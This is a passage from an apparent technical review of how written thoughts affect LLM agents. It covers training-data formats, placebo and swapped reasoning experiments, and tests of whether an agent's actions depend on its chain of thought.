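- 187 chain-of-thought attempts, each rewritten as one long thought followed by the action of giving the answer.
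- 47 long trajectories in which a prompt asked GPT-4 to reflect on its progress at the sixth and tenth steps, following a method called Reflexion.

They then fine-tuned other models on these teacher trajectories. GPT-3.5 gave these results:

| Training data | Correct answers | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 39.4% | 3.2 |
| ReAct and chain of thought | 41.0% | 2.7 |
| ReAct and reflection | 38.8% | 3.8 |
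| All three | 40.0% | 3.0 |

The best and worst mixtures differ by only 11 of the test's 500 questions. The effect also depended on the model. Adding chain of thought helped Llama-2 but hurt CodeLlama, a version of Llama for programming. Training on all three formats gave the largest CodeLlama its best result and the two smaller ones their worst.

The fine-tuned model in effect chooses a format while writing its first thought, since it has no separate component for making that choice. If the thought reaches an answer, the obvious next action is to give it, and if the thought ends with something to look up, the next action is a search. Reflection can change the course of a long attempt. In one example, a model trained only on ReAct kept adding "during the Libyan Civil War" to its searches and found nothing useful. A model also trained on reflections identified the problem, searched for "during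 his rule" instead, and found the answer.

Chen and colleagues compare the model's choices with choosing a method at random, which scored 32.4%, and with picking whichever method worked best on each question, which scored 52.0%. Neither comparison is a good measure of how well the model chooses. An agent trained only on ReAct scored 39.4%, so learning to choose added about 1.6 points at best. The 52.0% overstates what better choices could achieve, because several attempts at a question are more likely to include a right answer than one attempt, even if all the methods are equally good.

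Adding chain of thought had a much larger effect when GPT-3.5 was trained on three sets of questions instead of one. Accuracy rose from 55.5% to 72.9% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 43.2% to 50.4% on Bamboogle, whose questions were not in the training data. But the addition also increased the number of trajectories from 1,344 to 2,470, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

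It probably matters which model produced the examples. GPT-4's successful chain-of-thought attempts show which questions GPT-4 can answer without searching. A weaker model trained on them may learn to answer from memory even when it doesn't know the answer. A model trained on its own successes would largely avoid this, because the filter would keep an answer given without searching only if that model got it right.

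### Separating the reasoning from the format

A model trained on ReAct trajectories learns a layout as well as a way of reasoning. A label precedes each thought and action, and tool-call details often follow a strict computer-readable syntax. *Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama2-7B learned the layout quickly but predicted the content much less accurately. The model's training loss, which measures prediction error, fell to 0.04 for the layout but only to 0.54 for the content.

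They therefore rewrote public agent datasets as ordinary conversations. The thought became a normal reply, and short follow-up messages asked for the tool's name and then for its inputs. This raised scores from 61.8 to 64.9 on T-Eval, a test of tool use, and from 25.4 to 27.9 on HotpotQA.

Chen and colleagues also divided the training text by the ability it teaches and halved each part in turn:

| Training text | T-Eval | HotpotQA |
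|---|---|---|
| Everything | 64.9 | 27.9 |
| Half of the reasoning | 63.8 | 27.4 |
| Half of the tool choices | 65.3 | 29.0 |
| Half of the tool inputs | 64.6 | 28.1 |
| Half of the format examples | 65.9 | 27.5 |

Halving the reasoning was the only change that lowered both scores. The differences are small, but they fit Liu and colleagues' finding that agents often improve when training puts less weight on the choice of action. The final mixture, which gave reasoning four times the weight of tool choices, scored 66.3 and 28.5 with less than half the training tokens of the full rewritten data.

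Agent training can also teach a model to write ReAct labels such as "Thought:" and "Action:" when the user only wants to talk. To counter this, the researchers added conversations that called for a plain answer because no tool was available or the user didn't need one. When a plain answer was needed, the share of responses containing these labels fell from 15.6% to 9.9%, and the T-Eval score hardly changed. All these results come from Llama 2, which is far weaker than current models, so the benefit of rewriting the format may be smaller today.

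### Where the thoughts come from

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, found that the agent format can also make a teacher model less accurate. Their teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved 79.2% of a set of mathematics problems with plain chain of thought but only 69.2% as an agent that could write and run code. With plain chain of thought, it typically began by working out what the problem required, whereas as an agent it often went straight to execution, with openings such as "I will calculate the sum".

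Their remedy is the *first-thought prefix*. The teacher first reasons about the problem without tools. The program places only the opening step of that reasoning at the start of the agent's first thought, and the agent continues from there. The completed thought is still a forward thought. The students learn from the successful trajectories and don't need the prefix on new problems.

The prefix raised the seven-billion-parameter student's average score on eight tests of facts and mathematics by 2.4 points, and those of three smaller students by 0.7 to 1.1. Of the 32 individual scores, 17 rose and 14 fell. All four students improved on Bamboogle, but three got worse on MuSiQue, whose questions require three pieces of information. Kang and colleagues found that students trained with the prefix made fewer searches. They suggest that the new openings make an agent more likely to state facts in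 its thoughts instead of looking them up, which increases the risk that it will make them up.

A more drastic way to combine reasoning with tools is to *stitch* them together after the fact. Someone takes a long chain of thought and replaces some of its steps with tool calls and their results. The model that wrote the reasoning never decided to use a tool, so the text around the call may not explain why the call was needed or what to do if it failed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, a submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, compares an existing stitched dataset with trajectories from agents that used the tools throughout. It reports accuracy on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts:

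| Model and test | Stitched trajectories | Real trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 6.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 5.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 4.4% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 3.7% | 29.8% |

The paper attributes the difference to real trajectories containing analysis before a call, checks during execution, and recovery from errors. This is plausible, but the two datasets came from different groups and may also differ in their questions, size and quality. One result suggests a more basic fault. After Qwen3-4B was trained on stitched data, its most common answer on AIME 2024 was right only 0.01% of the time, although 4.4% of its individual attempts were right. That could happen if most attempts ended without a usable answer. A cleaner experiment would stitch tool calls into solutions to the same problems that the real agent had solved, with the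 same model writing both the solutions and the real trajectories.

### Short and long thoughts

*OpenCUA* describes three lengths of text for each step of its desktop agent. The shortest is a brief statement of the action. The middle length adds, before that statement, a thought that reviews what has changed, recalls earlier steps, corrects errors and plans ahead. The longest also begins with a description of the screen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote this text afterwards for recorded human actions.

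The developers train on a mixture of all three. They argue that the short text is tied most closely to the action, the thought adds planning, and the screen description adds useful detail but also irrelevant elements. Based on ablations, they use the middle level when running the agent. The short examples in the mixture train the model to act without first writing out its reasons, which could strengthen the shortcut from history to action that Liu and colleagues describe.

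Training on only the screens and actions from 27,000 trajectories gave a success rate of 4.4% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The full method reached 18.5% with a dataset of the same size and 9.8% with only 7,000 trajectories. Thoughts probably account for much of this difference, but the full method also changed how the agent saw its history and added other kinds of training data.

The developers also report that agents trained with thoughts benefit more from repeated attempts. Given 50 steps per attempt, one seven-billion-parameter agent solved 18.4% of the tasks on a single attempt and 39.2% in at least one of 16 attempts. Random variation in the thoughts explains little of that increase. When the developers made the agent always choose its most likely output, the figures were 20.1% and 38.6%. Tiny differences between runs, such as the date shown by the system, were enough to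 make the agent act differently.

Long thoughts may be more useful for teaching a model than for its later use. The OpenCUA developers trained their largest model first on a wide range of reasoning behaviors, then on denser thoughts that kept the most useful parts, especially reflection. It completed 45.0% of tasks on a revised version of OSWorld, against 34.8% for their next-largest model, but it also had more than twice as many parameters and more training data.

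Reinforcement learning can penalize length directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* combines a penalty for overlong responses with looser limits on how far each update can change the model. Qwen3-4B reached 68.1% on AIME 2025 with this combination and 40.9% with a more conservative method. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty, which was only one of the changes. The paper also reports that agents that reason deliberately and make few tool calls do better than agents that call tools constantly or reason at great length without using tools.

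### Thinking in the planner or throughout

Some agents divide the work into roles. A planner decides what to do next, for example, and hands searches or calculations to other parts of the system. Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, tested whether thinking should be confined to the planner. They used one Qwen3 model in all the roles, changing its prompt for each, and did no training. The test was GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for research and several steps of work:

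| Model | No thinking | Planner only | Thinking throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B-Instruct | 16.4% | 18.2% | 15.8% |
| 4B | 13.3% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 8B | 10.3% | 12.7% | 16.4% |
| 14B | 17.6% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| 32B | 25.5% | 20.6% | 23.0% |

Planner-only thinking did best for just one model, 4B-Instruct, which had extra training in following instructions. There it beat no thinking by three questions out of 165. The other 4B model and the largest model did best without thinking, while the 8B and 14B models did best with thinking throughout. These results don't support a general rule that small agents should think only when planning.

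In two cases, the 32B model did worse with thinking than without it. One question gives the positions of houses along a road and asks for the smallest number of phone towers that will cover them. Without thinking, the model sent the problem to the coding tool and correctly answered three, but with thinking it tried to work out the answer itself and said zero. In the other case, thinking led the model to make 15 searches, moving from a museum photograph to the founder of a security company and the American army in 1813, until it reached the limit on tool calls. Without thinking, it needed three searches.

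Thinking increased total tool calls at every model size, but in cases like the phone towers it replaced a necessary call. The first-thought prefix had a similar side effect on searches. A filter or reward that checks only the final answer would not penalize a trained agent for skipping a necessary call when it happens to calculate or remember correctly.

### Keeping or dropping earlier thoughts

After the agent acts, its developers can leave the thought in the history or remove it. If o stands for an observation, z for a thought and a for an action, the agent's history before its third thought is one of the following:

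kept: task, o₁, z₁, a₁, o₂, z₂, a₂, o₃

dropped: task, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, o₃

Dropping thoughts saves space, which matters on long tasks, and stops an early mistake from misleading the agent later. But a thought can then influence later steps only through the action that immediately follows it, so the agent has to work out its plan again at each step or store it elsewhere, such as in a file.

Problems arise when training and use follow different rules for keeping earlier thoughts. Suppose an agent compares trains and writes that the 9:40 is the cheapest. Several steps later, when the price page is out of view, it books the 9:40. If the developers delete earlier thoughts before training, the history no longer contains a reason to prefer that train, and the model learns to pick a train without evidence. Generating the trajectories under the same rule would avoid this, because an agent that can't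 reread its notes has to look up the price again or fail.

It is just as easy to create the opposite mismatch, by training a model with its earlier thoughts in view and then running it with software that strips them out. The model may have relied on those thoughts as notes. MiniMax's developers train M2 on interleaved trajectories, and if these keep earlier thoughts in the history, anyone who runs the model needs to pass the thoughts back at each step. A related mismatch may have hurt the performance of TimeWarp's action-only agents.

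The *OpenCUA* agent keeps a short statement of each earlier action and, by default, three screenshots, but not the full thoughts. The developers chose this to fit more steps into the history. They argue that the memory part of each new thought helps make up for the missing earlier thoughts.

In *Robotouille*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025) tested prompted agents in a simulated kitchen, keeping different parts of the previous step in view and dropping everything older. When the prompt asked for a plan before each action, the agent solved three of nine tasks with its last thought and action in view, and two of nine with only its last action. Without the request for a plan, it solved one of nine either way. A difference of one task is far too small to show whether keeping the thought helps. The kitchen also returned a full description of its state after every action, so old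 thoughts were less useful than they would be on a website where earlier pages disappear.

### The evidence for each choice

| Design choice | Best evidence | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, free thoughts instead of dense, restricted ones | Yao and colleagues; prompted agent | Better, but frequency and content changed together |
| Adding plain reasoning to ReAct data | Chen and colleagues, *FireAct*; teacher's thoughts | Helps some models and hurts others |
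| Adding reflection to ReAct data | Chen and colleagues, *FireAct*; teacher's thoughts | Slightly worse for GPT-3.5 |
| More weight on reasoning than on tool choices | Chen and colleagues, *Agent-FLAN*; public datasets | Slightly better |
| First-thought prefix | Kang and colleagues; teacher's thoughts | Slightly better on average, with fewer searches |
| Real trajectories instead of stitched ones | *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*; two separate datasets | Much better, but the datasets may differ in other ways |
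| Reflective thoughts of mixed length | *OpenCUA*; teacher's hindsight thoughts | Much better than actions alone, as part of a larger set of changes |
| Thinking only in the planner | Żywot and colleagues; prompted agents | No consistent effect |
| Keeping the last thought in the history | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues; prompted agents | Unclear |

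## Altering what the thoughts say

Researchers have tested whether the meaning of the thoughts matters, or only their presence, length or form, by changing their content, first in the worked examples in prompts and later in training data. Comparing agents with and without thoughts cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Placebo thoughts in prompts

Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, edited the ReAct prompts for ALFWorld. Each prompt contains two worked examples of the same type of task that the agent is about to attempt. The researchers changed the examples in these ways:

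- They moved all the thoughts to the start, so that "Now I find a spraybottle" became "Once I find a spraybottle". In a second version they also replaced the names with "the object" and "the desired location".
- They replaced each thought with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step.
- They reversed the order of the sentences within each thought.
- In place of advice about what to do next, they showed two impossible actions and the reply "Nothing happens". Another version added a thought explaining why the action had failed.
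- They took both examples from a different type of task.

The models copied whatever style of thought the examples contained. These are the success rates, on 134 tasks for the GPT-3.5 models and 60 for the others:

| Worked examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
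| Thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts at the start, no names | 41.0% | 50.7% | 26.6% | 46.6% |
| Placebo | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Reversed sentences | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Failed actions | 43.3% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Failed actions, explained | 41.6% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Different type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

Bhambri and colleagues attribute ReAct's success to the similarity between the examples and the new task, not to the position or content of the thoughts, because only the last change ruined every model's performance. They argue that the model mostly retrieves and imitates what is in the prompt.

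The placebo results support a narrower conclusion, that the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered where thoughts helped. Real thoughts beat no thoughts in two of the four models, GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude 3 Opus, and the placebo did worse than real thoughts in both. For Claude the difference was 16 tasks out of 60. The placebo beat real thoughts only in the two models that did better with no thoughts, and it never beat having no thoughts. Moving the thoughts to the start keeps their advice in the prompt, so it doesn't test whether content matters. Bhambri and colleagues note that moving them works in ALFWorld because the environment doesn't change on its own.

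The evidence for similarity has a weakness too, because some agents may have failed for lack of a command that their examples didn't show. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes an agent that had to heat something but saw examples of putting an object somewhere, which don't show the command for heating. A better test used examples of putting away one object for the task of putting away two, which needs no new commands. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate still fell from 52% to 9%.

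*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) shuffled the steps of agents' past trajectories or replaced whole trajectories with ones from unrelated tasks. It found that prompted agents relied strongly on the raw trajectories but used condensed lessons from the same experience inconsistently.

Some of the scores probably reflect formatting problems. GPT-4o solved no ALFWorld tasks in any version, because it added justifications that the program couldn't parse. GPT-3.5-Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with an invalid action. On WebShop, every model succeeded in 8% of tasks or fewer, which leaves little room for any change to make a difference. Verma and colleagues first reported a baseline ReAct score of 44.7% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, which made the examples with failed actions look like an improvement. The later version of their study reported 50.7%, and all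 four changes to the content scored below that.

Similar doubts about thoughts came from agents that work from images. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) compared prompted models with and without thoughts in Minecraft, in phone apps and in repairing the styling of web pages:

| Model | Minecraft | Phone apps | Web styling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with thoughts | 55.2% | 30.4% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o, without | 48.3% | 31.9% | 38.2% |
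| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with thoughts | 56.0% | 29.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without | 55.2% | 31.1% | 17.6% |

The largest difference, GPT-4o's in Minecraft, is eight tasks out of 116. These models are now old, and the researchers only prompted them.

### Training on the search log of another maze

The most striking result in favor of meaningless reasoning comes from mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through grids of 30 by 30 cells. The reasoning text was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* always examines next the cell with the lowest value of

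f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The log records each cell that the algorithm adds to its list and each one it finishes with, so a program can check every line.

One model learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its correct log followed by the path. Another learned from the same mazes and paths, but with the logs shuffled among them, so each log described a search through some other maze. A third learned from the paths alone. In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 mazes with the logs written as English sentences. The table gives the share of test mazes for which each model found a valid path:

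| Model and test | Path only | Correct log | Log of another maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, familiar kind of maze | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| From scratch, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| From scratch, caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar kind of maze | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

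For models trained from scratch, training on swapped logs worked as well as training on correct ones, and far better than training on none. The model trained on swapped logs never produced a valid log for the maze it was given. The gap was even larger for a second pair of models, trained on mazes with loops and open areas, which scored 56.2% with correct logs and 89.1% with swapped ones. Repeating the training from a different random start gave 64.9% and 86.8%.

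Reinforcement learning with GRPO did not restore the logs' meaning. In the second pair, the model trained on correct logs improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Correct logs may have been harder for the models to produce. The two models trained on them wrote malformed logs in 36% and 31% of responses, compared with 10% and 4% for the models trained on swapped logs. Valmeekam and colleagues also report that models often kept writing until they ran out of space. A model that attempts a real search in an unfamiliar maze can lose its place in the search, whereas one that recites a typical log only has to finish it. The better results from swapped logs on unfamiliar mazes therefore don't show that a correct search is useless to a model that can complete it.

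The Qwen3-8B results differ from the others on the central point, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent. In mazes with long corridors, training with correct logs scored 21 points higher than training on paths alone, while training with swapped logs brought no gain. In caves, both kinds of log lowered scores, and swapped logs lowered them more. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen3-8B may already have been trained on mazes, and there is only one such experiment. Still, developers build language-model agents from pretrained models, so these rows are more relevant to agents than the first three.

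### Damaged reasoning in mathematics

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered long solutions to mathematics problems, starting with 4,618 correct ones by QwQ-32B-Preview. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered set. The model averaged 56.7% on four mathematics tests before training and 66.3% after training on the unaltered solutions. To change the order or selection of steps, they first had another model split the reasoning into steps. In these versions, they left the final written solution after the reasoning unchanged.

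| Change to the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Solutions that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

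Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The model trained on shuffled steps lacked this structure. More than 92% of its responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

The conclusion is too strong as a claim about content. A solution with a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound reasoning, and a model can learn a method from text with many wrong digits because the words around them are right. Using steps from other problems changes content as well as structure, and it hurt performance more than any other change except making all the digits random. The model did five points worse than when the reasoning was deleted altogether. The collapse with fully random digits is harder to interpret, since training on them may simply have taught the model to write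 random numbers in its answers.

### A test on robots

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), Chen, Belkhale and colleagues studied robot arms controlled by fine-tuned vision-language models, a setting closer to agents. Other models had annotated recorded demonstrations with thoughts about the plan, the next movement and the positions of objects. In one version of the training, the researchers replaced these thoughts with meaningless tokens. They matched the number of tokens to the range of lengths of the real thoughts and kept the tokens at test time, so the robot had a similar amount of extra computation.

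In simulation, robots trained with meaningless tokens did no better than one trained without thoughts. Training with real thoughts raised success on the standard test to about 90%. Success also reached about 90% when a random share of the training examples had no thoughts, even though that robot then acted without writing any. Another robot learned first only to write thoughts and then only to act, and gained 5.4 points. Much of the benefit in simulation evidently came during training, as the model learned from the thoughts which features of a scene matter. On a real arm, however, the robot that still wrote its thoughts performed best.

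### Four explanations

In the small maze models, a log of another maze raised success from 10% to 83%, even though it contains nothing about the path. This is evidence against the idea that thoughts help because they carry information, since irrelevant thoughts should then help less than real ones. In every pretrained model, however, irrelevant text did at most a few points better than leaving the reasoning out.

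A thought might also carry information that its English meaning doesn't reveal. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats reasoning tokens as storage for a computation that continues from one token to the next, and the model need not use the words in them as a reader would. A false thought could then still be useful. The swapped logs give little support to this idea, because the logs in their training data were unrelated to the paths that followed.

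Much of the wording in an agent's earlier reasoning also seems to be redundant. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) removed random parts of that reasoning from the agent's context. Removing 5% to 40% of the tokens raised the average score over four groups of tasks from 62.7 to about 68, although the score for one group fell every time.

The second explanation is that thoughts help by giving the model more computation. If so, filler of the same length should also help, but in the robot experiments it didn't. Bhambri and colleagues' placebo is weaker evidence against this explanation, because it was a short sentence and the models had no training in using it. The maze models that learned from swapped logs could have benefited from extra computation, or they could have learned more about mazes from the extra training text. A control with logs of meaningless tokens would have separated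 these possibilities, but the study didn't include one.

Thoughts may instead *regularize the format*, making the model's output more predictable and its actions less likely to be malformed. If so, thoughts with a regular layout should help even when they are irrelevant. Valmeekam and colleagues found some support for this by swapping only part of the logs in a set of 50,000 mazes. Success was 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, but with all the logs swapped it matched or exceeded the result for correct logs. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. The Qwen3-8B result is evidence against this as a general explanation, since perfectly regular swapped logs gave that model no advantage. In mathematics, too, replacing more steps only made the results worse, though mixing steps from many problems also destroys the order within each solution.

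Finally, a thought may *mark the kind of task*, which cues the model to follow a familiar pattern of behavior. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare reasoning text to an addition to the prompt that brings a problem closer to the model's training data. This would explain why ALFWorld agents did fairly well with thoughts about "the object" and "the desired location", which contain little besides the type of task. Specific names seem to help too, since restoring them raised success by 3 to 13 points in all five models that Bhambri and colleagues tested this way. The individual differences are uncertain because some models were tested on only 60 tasks, but they all go in the same direction.

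### Whether the results carry over to agents

Altering the thoughts could hurt an agent more than it hurts a model solving a maze. A maze or a mathematics problem is complete before the reasoning starts, so the model can ignore irrelevant reasoning and look at the problem again. An agent's thoughts have to track a situation that its actions keep changing, and they may be the only record of a page it can no longer see. If a developer shuffles the thoughts in the mug example so that "I have the mug, so only the desk is left" comes first, the agent has not yet found a mug, and the false statement stays in its history.

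Altering the thoughts could also hurt less. The next observation may correct the mistake, and when the history already determines the action, the agent can learn to ignore the thought. Evidence from robots doesn't settle the question, because robots differ from text agents in another way. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) points out that a language model's reasoning and answer are part of the same text, while a robot has to connect words to motor commands, which imitation alone cannot guarantee.

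No published study appears to have trained a language-model agent on trajectories with shuffled, swapped or deliberately false thoughts and compared it with the same agent trained on the originals. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) alters the thoughts in its training trajectories, but it does so to make them concise and consistent with the known actions. Other experiments edit an agent's thoughts after training, as *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) does with a robot. These experiments test how the agent uses a thought, not what it learned from training on thoughts.

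The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. A developer could take one set of self-generated trajectories, leave the observations and actions alone, and train the same model on several versions of the thoughts. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in whether the benefit of thoughts survives:

| Thoughts in the training data | Information | Computation | Regular format | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
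| Swapped between tasks of the same type | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Swapped between tasks of different types | Lost | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Replaced with uniform filler of the same length | Lost | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Same content and length, but a different layout each time | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |

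## Tests of whether the action depends on the thought

To test whether an agent uses a thought it has just written, researchers change the thought and check whether the agent acts differently. The results give evidence about whether the thought is "post-hoc" in one sense, meaning that the action was already settled when the agent wrote the thought.

### The basic tests

Lanham and colleagues are the source of most of these tests. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampled 100 pieces of reasoning per question, changed the reasoning, and made the model answer. Applied to the agent that thinks "No mug in the cupboard, but there is one on the counter. I will take that", the tests would look like this:

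| Test | What the experimenter does before forcing an action |
|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the thought off after "No mug in the cupboard" |
| Added mistake | Changes "on the counter" to "in the drawer" and lets the agent finish the thought |
| Filler | Replaces the thought with a row of dots of the same length |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the thought without changing its meaning |

Later studies often skip the thought altogether or transplant one from another situation.

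In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, filler did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. Dependence on the reasoning varied greatly by task. The reasoning changed the model's answer in more than 60% of cases on algebra word problems but in fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Dependence also had little relation to how much the reasoning helped. On a logic exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra. An agent that succeeds equally often with and without thoughts may therefore still be acting on them.

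With agents, the experimenter also has to choose whether to measure the effect on the next action or on the final answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one thought with a contradictory one, runs the agent again from that point, and compares the final answers. An agent that opens the wrong drawer because of the altered thought may correct the mistake and still finish the task, so an unchanged final answer doesn't show that the thought had no effect on the next action. Experimenters can avoid this problem by making the agent produce a single action right after the altered thought and comparing that action with the original.

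*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) instead has the model state its decision before explaining it, so the explanation cannot affect the decision. But this order also trains the model to predict the decision from the observation alone, whereas putting the reasoning first trains it to predict the decision from both the observation and the reasoning. A difference in performance could therefore come from this difference in training or from the model's use of the reasoning.

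### Prompt actions and CoT actions improve together

Liu and colleagues introduced the comparison between prompt actions and CoT actions, and tracked both during training in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BFCL. They obtained prompt actions by starting the model's response with the marker that opens an action, so the model could not write a thought first. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on successful trajectories from GPT-5.4, so the thoughts in those data came from a teacher. They also trained agents with GRPO, in which the agents learned from their own thoughts, and repeated some tests with a Llama model.

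On held-out steps, accuracy against the reference action rose in parallel during fine-tuning for actions chosen with chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning and actions chosen without it. The two actions also agreed with each other more often. On new ALFWorld tasks, thinking before acting gave about the same advantage at every stage of training. When GPT-5.4 compared the two actions for the same situation, it preferred the CoT action at a steady rate. Its judgments matched those of people in 93 of 100 cases.

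The researchers also took a conflicting thought, one that had led to a different action in another situation, inserted all or part of it after the current history, and forced an action. Model checkpoints saved later in training kept the original prompt action more often in all three environments, and the trend was similar under reinforcement learning. Agents also kept the prompt action more often on unfamiliar types of task than on familiar ones, although their prompt actions were no more stable on the unfamiliar types. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents reason less well about unfamiliar tasks, so their reasoning is less able to change the action.

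Based on these results, they argue that training strengthens a shortcut from history to action. Unlike thought collapse, this can happen while the thoughts remain sensible.

The constant advantage of CoT actions is weaker evidence about the thoughts than it looks. Here is an invented example, in which a thought never turns a right action into a wrong one:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
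|---|---|---|
| Prompt action is right | 50% | 80% |
| CoT action is right | 60% | 90% |
| Advantage of CoT actions | 10 points | 10 points |
| Prompt-action errors that the thought corrects | 20% | 50% |

The advantage stays the same while the thoughts become much better at correcting the remaining errors, which are probably the harder ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle whether reasoning ability improved, but the results do show that much of the improvement remains when the agent writes no thought.

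An agent may also ignore a conflicting thought because the thought is wrong for its situation, even if its actions normally depend on its thoughts. For example, a thought taken from another situation may recommend taking an object that isn't in the room, and a competent agent should ignore it. In the experiments for *Agentic Critical Training*, the trained model became much better at rejecting wrong arguments that researchers inserted, but it still chose better after reasoning for itself. A fairer test would insert a thought that the same agent wrote about an almost identical history.

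### Attention and gradients

Liu and colleagues explain the shift by the length of agents' histories. When the model writes an action, nearly 80% of its attention goes to the text before the thought. They argue that this text also gets most of the training signal. For action token t, an attention layer computes a weighted sum

o_t = Σ_i α_{t,i} v_i,

where v_i is a vector computed from token i and α_{t,i} is the attention that token i receives. If L_t is the loss on the action token, then

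∂L_t / ∂v_i = α_{t,i} · δ_t, with δ_t = ∂L_t / ∂o_t.

The factor δ_t is the same for every i, so a token's share of the signal along this path equals its share of the attention. If the history already predicts the action, training will tend to strengthen the direct route from history to action and make the action depend less on the thought.

Measuring the gradients directly gave a similar result. The text before the thought received about 73% of the total in ALFWorld, 77% to 79% in ScienceWorld and 83% to 85% in BFCL, with little difference between model sizes.

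These totals partly reflect length, which Liu and colleagues intended because they regard the length of the history as part of the cause. But a large total doesn't mean that the history determines the choice. If a 1,000-token history gets 80% of the attention and a 100-token thought gets the other 20%, each token of the thought still gets two and a half times as much as each token of the history. Some of the attention to the history may also serve only to get the wording of the command right. The ALFWorld prompt lists the permitted actions, and an agent that has already decided in its thought to take the mug still has to copy the exact wording from that list.

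### Training less on the action

To weaken the shortcut, Liu and colleagues masked (left out) the loss on the action for a random 30% of the training examples. In reinforcement learning, they applied the same mask and left the advantages unchanged. They compared it with DPO, which in this case taught the model to prefer the right response to one from an unrelated situation, and with an earlier method called FRODO. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

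| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Supervised, 30% masked | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| FRODO | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| DPO, 30% masked | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Masking alone beat FRODO only in ALFWorld, but masking with DPO did best everywhere. With GRPO, masking also helped on unfamiliar types of task:

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
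|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.44 | 0.63 → 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the gains from masking under GRPO were between zero and four points.

The agents' behavior changed roughly as the explanation predicts. With masking, CoT actions generally had a larger advantage in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, though not consistently in BFCL. Agents also no longer became more resistant to conflicting thoughts during training. However, the advantage of CoT actions can also grow because prompt actions get worse.

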